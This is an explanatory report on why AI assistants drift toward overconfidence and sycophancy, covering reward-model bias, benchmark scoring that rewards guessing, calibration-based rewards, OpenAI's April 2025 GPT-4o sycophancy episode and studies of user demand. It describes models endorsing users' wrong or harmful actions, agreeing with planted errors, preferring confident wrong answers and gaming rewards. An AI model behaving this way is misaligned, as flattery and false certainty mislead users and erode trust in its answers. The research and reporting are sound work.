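If raters choose the confident version 60% of the time, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1, and the gap between the scores is ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

In the final stage, training looks for the model with the highest value of:

average score − β × drift from the starting model

The penalty for drifting is there because the reward model is only a rough guide to quality, and a model with no restraint could learn to write strange answers that happen to score well. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the best compromise, which for two possible answers comes to:

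new odds = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

If the starting model gave the two versions equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of the trained model giving the confident version are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model would hedge less than 2% of the time, down from half, even though four in ten raters preferred the hedge. The table shows how often the trained model would give the confident version for other values.

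| Penalty weight (β) | Raters choose confidence 52% of the time | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 88% | 98% |

The example shows how much a small bias could grow, but not how much it grows in practice, because the figures describe the end point of perfect training and real training usually stops earlier. The penalty weight, β, is also hard to interpret without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

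Training amplifies raters' preference for accuracy in the same way. If raters chose right answers over wrong ones 75% of the time, the score gap would be ln(3), or about 1.10, and a hedged right answer would easily outscore a confident wrong one. But a model can gain those points only when it can identify the right answer, whereas it can always leave out a hedge. So on questions the model can't answer, where a hedge would be most useful, rewards for accuracy do the least to offset the pressure to sound sure.

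Raters who checked the facts could reverse the pressure to sound sure. For example, they might choose the confident version 60% of the time when the answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. If the model's chance of being right is p, the confident version's average advantage would be 0.41 × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. Training would then favour hedging on answers that were probably wrong, provided the reward model could also distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

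### Do raters and reward models prefer assertive answers?

An early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), varied how assertive and complex the answers were. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness skewed how they marked errors, so tone can sway even raters whose job is to look for mistakes. The study also offered preliminary evidence that preference training increases assertiveness disproportionately.

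DeVilling argues that preference training makes models indifferent to truth, because raters reward fluency and penalise "I don't know". The paper has no new measurements of what raters prefer, and its conclusion is too strong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that overall preference scores reflected many types of error, although they gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which preference training reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

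Leng and colleagues later tested reward models directly by attaching confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and recording how the scores changed. According to *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), Leng's team found that reward models were commonly biased against expressions of uncertainty. To check whether newer reward models still had this bias, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five, four of which were at or near the top of a public ranking, on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

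Each answer came in a direct form ("The answer is...") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). A good reward model would rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five reward models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6%.

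In the study of hedging described at the start, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones. A hedge is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, which could be some reason for a reward model to score hedged answers lower. But on many of these questions, the reward model could pick the right answer and stopped picking it once it contained a hedge. An assistant trained on such scores could get a higher score for a direct wrong answer than for a cautious right one.

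Fein and colleagues also found a simple way to reduce the bias. They recorded each reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. They averaged the activations for each version and took the difference to get a direction that represents hedging, then removed that component before the reward model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models tended to score direct answers higher on questions they had got right and hedged answers higher on those they had got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

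The same approach worked less consistently on explicit confidence labels. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether reward models favoured higher labels on questions they answered correctly. The table gives the correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Reward model | Unmodified | Half-strength correction | Full correction |
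|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full correction doubled the correlation for one reward model but damaged the two that had been best calibrated, presumably because it also removed useful information about confidence.

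Sycophancy was harder to fix than overconfidence. On questions they otherwise got right, the five reward models favored a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when a user suggested it. A similar correction could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. This is some evidence that overconfidence and sycophancy are separate problems in reward models, and that a company could fix the first without fixing the second.

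### What training on these rewards does

A biased reward model doesn't necessarily produce an overconfident assistant. Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant to test this, but Lamparth and colleagues used one of the same reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B, to train a small model from Meta's Llama family. Ordinary training on the reward model's scores didn't change the small model's stated confidence, its accuracy on TriviaQA (a test of general knowledge), or its ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

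This result is a counterexample to the idea that preference training always makes models more confident. But it comes from one small model that had already been trained as an assistant, and that earlier training may have removed most of the hedges that this round could have removed. Lamparth and colleagues measured the confidence the model stated when asked, which may change less than the phrasing of its ordinary answers.

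Confidence did rise when the researchers subtracted points for length to correct a different bias, since reward models sometimes favour long answers. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), raised average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 56% to 41%. The model also became worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, scoring 0.65 instead of 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

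Hedges make answers longer, so a penalty for length discourages them. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same under the penalty, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have thought the penalty had worked. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training and found that none had measured the effect on the trained model's confidence.

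Rewarding sycophancy had little effect on calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to agree with planted wrong answers. The model gained one point for agreeing and lost one for contradicting. Hedging earned 0.2 points, and words that expressed certainty earned up to 0.5 more. Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and compared it with the original model and a version trained on correct answers.

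| Model | Accuracy | Average calibration error | Largest calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.199 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.213 |
| Trained to be sycophantic | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.223 |

To calculate these errors, Sahoo grouped the answers by confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The average error was only 0.006 higher than the original model's. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time (p = 0.38), so the study did not find the feared "collapse" named in its title.

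The null result offers limited reassurance. Training may have had little effect because it was short and the model had already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled replies before training began. Sahoo also measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, which users don't see. The model could have started to write "definitely" more often without those probabilities changing. Because the reward favored certainty as well as agreement, even a large effect would not have shown that sycophancy caused it.

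### Rankings by user vote

Public rankings put similar pressure on developers. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts votes into ratings with much the same formula that reward models use. A model that wins 60% of its votes against another has a rating lead of 0.41, whether it won by being more accurate or by looking more impressive.

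Voters can see length, layout and tone at once, but they often can't tell whether an answer is true without looking it up. The operators of Chatbot Arena have responded by publishing rankings that adjust for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The adjustment adds style to the formula:

log-odds of winning = difference in quality + effect of style × difference in style

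If the winning model's answers were longer and the extra length accounted for 0.30 of its 0.41 lead, its lead in quality would be 0.11, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes. AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking judged by a language model, has a version that adjusts for length in a similar way.

Confidence is harder to adjust for than layout. A list contains the same facts with or without bullet points, but "I'm sure" and "I'm guessing" tell the reader different things. An adjustment that removed the whole effect of confident wording would also take credit away from a model that was confident only when it was right. Separating justified from unjustified confidence would require knowing which answers were correct, and the voters' questions often have no answer key. Lamparth and colleagues point out that neither Chatbot Arena nor length-controlled AlpacaEval reports whether correcting for one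 feature has shifted another, such as confidence.

Attempts to correct for length in reward models have already gone too far in some cases. Fein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the length of an answer and the score an older reward model gave it. Developers of newer models chose their training data to avoid this, but several of these models now penalise length so much that they sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long right one.

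Averages can hide this kind of overcorrection. When Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, the average correlation between length and score across all AlpacaEval questions fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original. A correction for confident wording could fail in the same way if it looked neutral overall but rewarded too much hedging on some questions and too little on others.

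### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, some guess always has a higher average score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

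Deducting points for errors changes this. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns 0, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To discourage answers that are less than 75% likely to be right, an examiner should therefore deduct 3 points for each error. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a deduction of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

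| Points lost for an error | Worth answering above | Expected score at 20% chance | Expected score at 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Several large exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers, but AI benchmarks rarely do. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, chosen from four public leaderboards in 2025, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix problems in real software.

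The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some are now much less useful for comparing leading models. But developers use scores like these throughout their work, from choosing training data to deciding which version to release. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that specialised hallucination tests can solve the problem, since a model that does well on one may score worse on all the other benchmarks.

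In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison described earlier. GPT-5-mini was again less accurate than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%) but made far fewer errors (20.8% against 76.8%) because it declined most of the questions. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, which shows that a company can accept lower accuracy on a test like this in exchange for fewer errors.

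Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how its answers will be scored, which they call an open rubric. When the instructions said that only right answers would earn credit and that the model should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, overtaking o4-mini at 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower in the first run largely because it declined questions it could have answered correctly.

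They then tested whether open rubrics would make developers more willing to adopt the safeguard mentioned earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question with and without this safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, marking not stated | Accuracy, marking stated | Score with stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
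| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced every model's accuracy when the marking was unstated, which would discourage a developer from using it, but it helped in every case when the marking was stated. The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks because Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard for that condition. The instructions told the model never to abstain, so it chose the better of its two answers instead. The last column provides the clearest evidence, since the model could still decline and the safeguard raised all four scores.

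Stating the penalty did not make the models well calibrated. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that few people tell a chatbot to answer only if it is 75% sure.

### Rewards that pay for calibration

Developers can build the same idea into training by asking the model for an answer and a confidence level, then rewarding both. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared many such rewards on three small models, using mathematics problems and questions about supplied texts, all of which had known answers.

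The simplest reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence. A better one adds the Brier penalty. If the model states confidence c, it receives:

- 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer
- −c² for a wrong answer

If a model states confidence c in an answer that has a true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p² − (c − p)². The model does best by stating its true chance, as with the Brier score alone, but the first term also rewards it for finding the right answer.

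Tan and colleagues show that a developer can build a suitable reward by averaging the penalty tests over every possible confidence threshold. Giving each threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) produces exactly the Brier-based reward above. Training a model on this reward is in effect giving it all the penalty tests at once, without revealing which threshold will apply.

The balance between the two parts matters a lot. The table shows how accurately a small Qwen model answered questions about texts from which the researchers had removed some sources.

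| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model scored only by the Brier penalty can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless. With the double penalty, an honest answer that has probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. Some replies were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues count these as wrong answers, although a user might welcome some of them as honest abstentions. But on one set of mathematics problems, the double penalty reduced accuracy to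 almost zero even on easy questions.

The balanced reward largely avoided these problems. On the mathematics problems shown in the calibration charts, models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, while the balanced reward produced well-calibrated confidence. Training can achieve this with little loss of accuracy, but only with a carefully chosen reward. The balanced reward usually lowered accuracy only slightly, by about one or two percentage points on the harder set of mathematics problems. Another reward, designed to lean towards underconfidence, reduced accuracy on easy questions in that set from 53% to 33%.

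All of these rewards need an answer key, so they suit arithmetic and trivia better than career advice or explanations of a war's causes, where developers still rely heavily on people's judgements. DeVilling suggests training raters to penalise unjustified claims and reward appropriate uncertainty. That would extend the remedy to questions without a key, but raters would need the time and knowledge to recognise unjustified claims.

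### Telling demand from convenience

The models that Tan and colleagues trained for correctness alone became overconfident, even though no person compared their replies or favored confident ones. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so a model that claimed 99% confidence earned the same as one that claimed 10%. Developers often use rewards and tests of this kind because it is easy to mark answers right or wrong, so some overconfidence may be a by-product of convenience.

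The two causes should also affect answers differently. Multiple-choice scoring counts only the chosen option, so "B, but I'm only 60% sure" earns as much as "B". Accuracy-only scoring therefore explains why a model guesses instead of abstaining, but not why it would leave out the hedge. A rater or reward model that favours confident wording scores a hedged answer lower than the same answer without the hedge. A lack of hedges is therefore better evidence that people prefer confident answers, while a lack of abstentions is better evidence of convenient scoring.

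The causes can overlap. Companies advertise benchmark scores because customers compare them, and a customer who picks the most accurate model on a chart may be rewarding guesses without knowing it. The customer wants accuracy, which the benchmark measures badly, so better scoring could meet that demand without changing what customers want.

If users prefer unwarranted confidence, a company that adopted better marking would lose some of their approval, so it would have a reason to resist the change. Fein, Kalai, Tan and their colleagues measured their remedies by test scores, calibration or accuracy, and did not check whether users liked the resulting answers less. Companies are better placed to find out, because they can release a more candid assistant to some users and see whether they keep coming back.

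## What usage data and sycophancy studies show about consumer demand

Before OpenAI updates ChatGPT, it gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of other users (an A/B test). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at in these tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures reflect whether people liked an answer or kept using ChatGPT, but they don't directly measure whether the answer was true.

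### What companies can see, and when

Suppose a user asks which documents a visa application needs, and the assistant confidently gives a list that omits one. The user clicks thumbs-up within seconds and returns the next day for help with a cover letter. Two months later, the application fails. By then the company may have used the thumbs-up in training, and the user has little reason to go back and change the rating. If the assistant had warned that the list might be incomplete, the user might have checked it, but might also not have clicked thumbs-up.

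| Signal | When it usually arrives | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Seconds | Tone, agreement, speed |
| Choice between two answers | Seconds | Length, layout, confident wording |
| Session length | Minutes or hours | The user is absorbed, or can't get a usable answer |
| Return visit | A day or a week | Habit, a new task |
| Cancellation | Weeks or months | Price, a better rival |
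| Discovery of an error | Minutes to years, or never | – |

Some of the early signals reflect accuracy, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But these signals are least informative about answers users can't quickly check.

A company with ChatGPT's traffic can detect very slight preferences. In a million side-by-side comparisons, chance would typically move the result by only about 0.05 percentage points. If users chose the more confident answer 50.5% of the time, the company would see the preference clearly, although no user would be aware of it.

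OpenAI has come to watch ChatGPT usage more closely over time. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues who had judged their work by how impressive the technology was. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

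### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and immediately ranked first on Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena). People who had worked on the model told the Wall Street Journal that it succeeded because OpenAI trained it on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT was showing them millions of times a day (Sam Schechner and colleagues, reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). OpenAI internally called this "local user preference optimization".

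Early versions that relied heavily on this training were not much better on OpenAI's internal tests in areas such as science and reasoning. But one did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously in LM Arena, and daily use of ChatGPT rose sharply. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

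In spring 2025, OpenAI built many candidates for the next update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH combined several changes, including changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Another change added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

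Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model, HH, felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. HH scored well on the other tests and users approved of it, so OpenAI overruled the doubters and finished releasing it on 25 April.

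Complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, from March, and finished about a day later. That version was also too agreeable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, but the company kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

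The complaints and the A/B results probably came from different people, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. An A/B test includes people who never post about ChatGPT, while public mockery comes from a vocal minority. Another possibility is that people enjoy flattery at first and then tire of it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. HH was available for only a few days, so nobody knows whether its users would have stayed.

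The episode is the best public evidence that a company can detect users' preference for agreeable answers and train it into a model, even unintentionally. It is much weaker evidence about confidence, because OpenAI's accounts describe flattery and validation but don't mention whether HH hedged less than the version it replaced.

It also shows that evidence of harm can emerge late. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. Altman had received strange emails from enthralled users in March, a month before HH, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. How far the chatbot caused these crises is disputed, and OpenAI is among those who consider the question unresolved.

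### Protests over a less agreeable model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, and restored GPT-4o for them.

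OpenAI remained under pressure to win back users. In October, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked for "better use of user signals" to achieve goals such as topping LM Arena, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it had changed its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balanced feedback against expert review and other tests.

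OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o the following month because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users were so upset that they tried to build their own replacements. The 0.1% figure suggests that few people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but it understates how many liked its manner, because the model was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. OpenAI had also made newer models warmer in response to protests and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm.

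The protesters asked for GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and for time to move creative work to another model. A company could meet those requests without overstating how likely an answer is to be right. As in the experiments on human advisers, people may want a particular manner without wanting false certainty. OpenAI's announcement also promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses", but this could mean fewer refusals or lectures as easily as fewer honest hedges.

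### Growth and advertising in 2026

OpenAI still measures itself by the size of its audience. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) repeated a report that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that losing subscribers remained a problem. By October, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

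Advertising has given OpenAI a new reason to want frequent use. A subscriber's flat fee stays the same however often they use the product, but more conversations create more chances to show adverts. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced in August that adverts were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after their launch, and were helping to pay for the free version. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief said in early December that the rate had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. These rates project revenue from a short period over a full year, so a holiday peak may exaggerate them.

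OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if no advertiser can buy a favourable answer, the company could gain by training the assistant to bring people back. That training could make the assistant overconfident if confident answers bring more people back, but OpenAI has not published return rates for more and less candid versions of ChatGPT.

### Agreement about personal conflicts

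Researchers outside the AI companies have directly tested how much people like AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did.

That figure comes from open-ended requests for advice, where people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The article's main text gives the difference between the models and people as 48%. Its charts suggest this means percentage points, which would put the models' endorsement rate at about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would put it at about 58%.

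The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose posts where the forum had ruled against the writer, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how people respond to sycophancy. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. One varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight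 rounds of messages. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the reply was sycophantic.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
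| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, sycophancy increased people's stated likelihood of returning by about 13% and their belief that they were in the right by about 25%. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. They rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but sycophancy swayed them just as much when they thought an AI had.

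Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Participants in their experiments clearly preferred approval to disapproval, but the experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approving. The researchers also recorded only whether participants said they would return, not whether they did.

The more important gap for the question of confidence is that both versions of the chatbot took a side. An adviser who has heard only one person's account of a quarrel should usually be unsure who was at fault, so "you were right" and "you were wrong" can be equally overconfident. A preference for the first doesn't show that people would reject "you may have been right, but I've heard only your side".

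### When more agreement doesn't help

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked whether people want chatbots to be more sycophantic than they already are. They recruited 1,510 Americans and used 30 decision problems from economics, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, or choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each participant faced ten problems. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or discussed the problem with a chatbot for up to four minutes.

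In some conversations, the researchers used a baseline chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT. In others, they instructed the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. They measured sycophancy mainly by counting arguments. About 62% of the baseline chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic chatbot's.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these choices determined which chatbot they got. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

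| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

Extra sycophancy made the chatbot slightly less popular on all three measures. The effect on reuse is the least certain and could be anything from a drop of about 3 points to almost no change. An increase, which a company would need to profit from more sycophancy, is unlikely. Switching to the better model made about three times as much difference as removing the extra sycophancy.

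Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether companies were making their models more sycophantic. They sent 60 standard opening messages, two for each problem, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some of the latest as of September 2026. Every model raised more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but 73.5% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot and all were less sycophantic than the modified one. Sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024.

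This comparison covers only a model's first reply to a stranger, so it could miss sycophancy that builds up over a long conversation or as an assistant learns about its user. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. In about 27% of cases, the replies contained no identifiable argument for either side, and the researchers counted these as balanced.

The chatbots' effect on decisions was also milder than experts had expected. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between them by about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about as wide as it was for people who decided alone, so the extra agreement cancelled most of that narrowing. The baseline chatbot also made participants somewhat more accurate on problems with a correct answer,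 and more confident in their decisions.

### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a supportive chatbot with an even more supportive one. Both results would follow if people like a chatbot more as it becomes moderately supportive, but equally or less as it becomes more supportive than that. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level people like best.

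The researchers' results give companies no reason to increase sycophancy. But the researchers did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline, so their results don't show whether a company would lose users by reducing sycophancy. The complaints about GPT-5 suggest that it might lose some, although ChatGPT's audience kept growing after the change.

The type of task also matters. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend has a self-image to protect, and approval can be rewarding in itself. Encouragement is less useful to someone estimating a tax bill for a bonus, who mainly needs the right number. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were more interested in talking to AI about problems that were complex or had a correct answer, and less interested in talking to it about moral problems. However, the study's moral problems, such as sharing $3 with a stranger, were less personal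 than a real conflict.

The chance to compare replies may also have played a part. Cheng and colleagues' participants each saw only one kind of reply, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's used both chatbots over the course of an hour. Empty encouragement may be easier to recognise next to something more useful. Ordinary users are more like Cheng and colleagues' participants in this respect, because they seldom see how a less agreeable assistant would have answered.

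OpenAI's A/B test is harder to reconcile with Conlon and Schwardmann's result. HH was more sycophantic than people were used to, yet users preferred it and came back more often. This evidence is more realistic because people used HH for their own purposes and for more than a few minutes. But HH also differed in other ways, so users may have liked something other than its sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann changed only the instructions about agreement, so their test isolates the effect of agreement better but is further from everyday use.

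### How selective agreement creates certainty

A sycophantic assistant can make its user overconfident without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how, using a classic psychology puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess "even numbers going up by 2", but in this version the rule was only that all three numbers were even.

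Suppose for simplicity that the numbers run from 1 to 20 and always go up. Only eight sets of three fit the narrow rule, "even numbers going up by 2", while 120 fit the broader rule, "even numbers". A user who thinks the two rules are equally likely asks for another example, and the assistant offers 8-10-12. If the user assumes that it picked the example at random from all those that fit the true rule, the odds change as follows:

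new odds = old odds × (chance of 8-10-12 under the narrow rule ÷ chance under the broad rule)

The chance of seeing this example is 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 120 under the true rule, so the odds in favour of the narrow rule rise from 1 to 1 to 15 to 1, a probability of about 94%. A second such example raises them to 225 to 1, or 99.6%. Both examples fit the true rule, and the user reasoned correctly from them, but wrongly assumed they were picked at random. The assistant chose them to match the user's guess. If it had picked at random, 112 of the 120 possible examples would have ruled out the narrow rule.

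Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. If users treat examples selected to match their guesses as independent evidence, the average belief in each possible rule across users does not change. But each user becomes increasingly certain of the rule they guessed, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

The researchers tested the prediction on 557 people, who discussed the puzzle with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Participants stated a rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in each of three rounds. In some groups, the researchers told the chatbot how to choose its examples.

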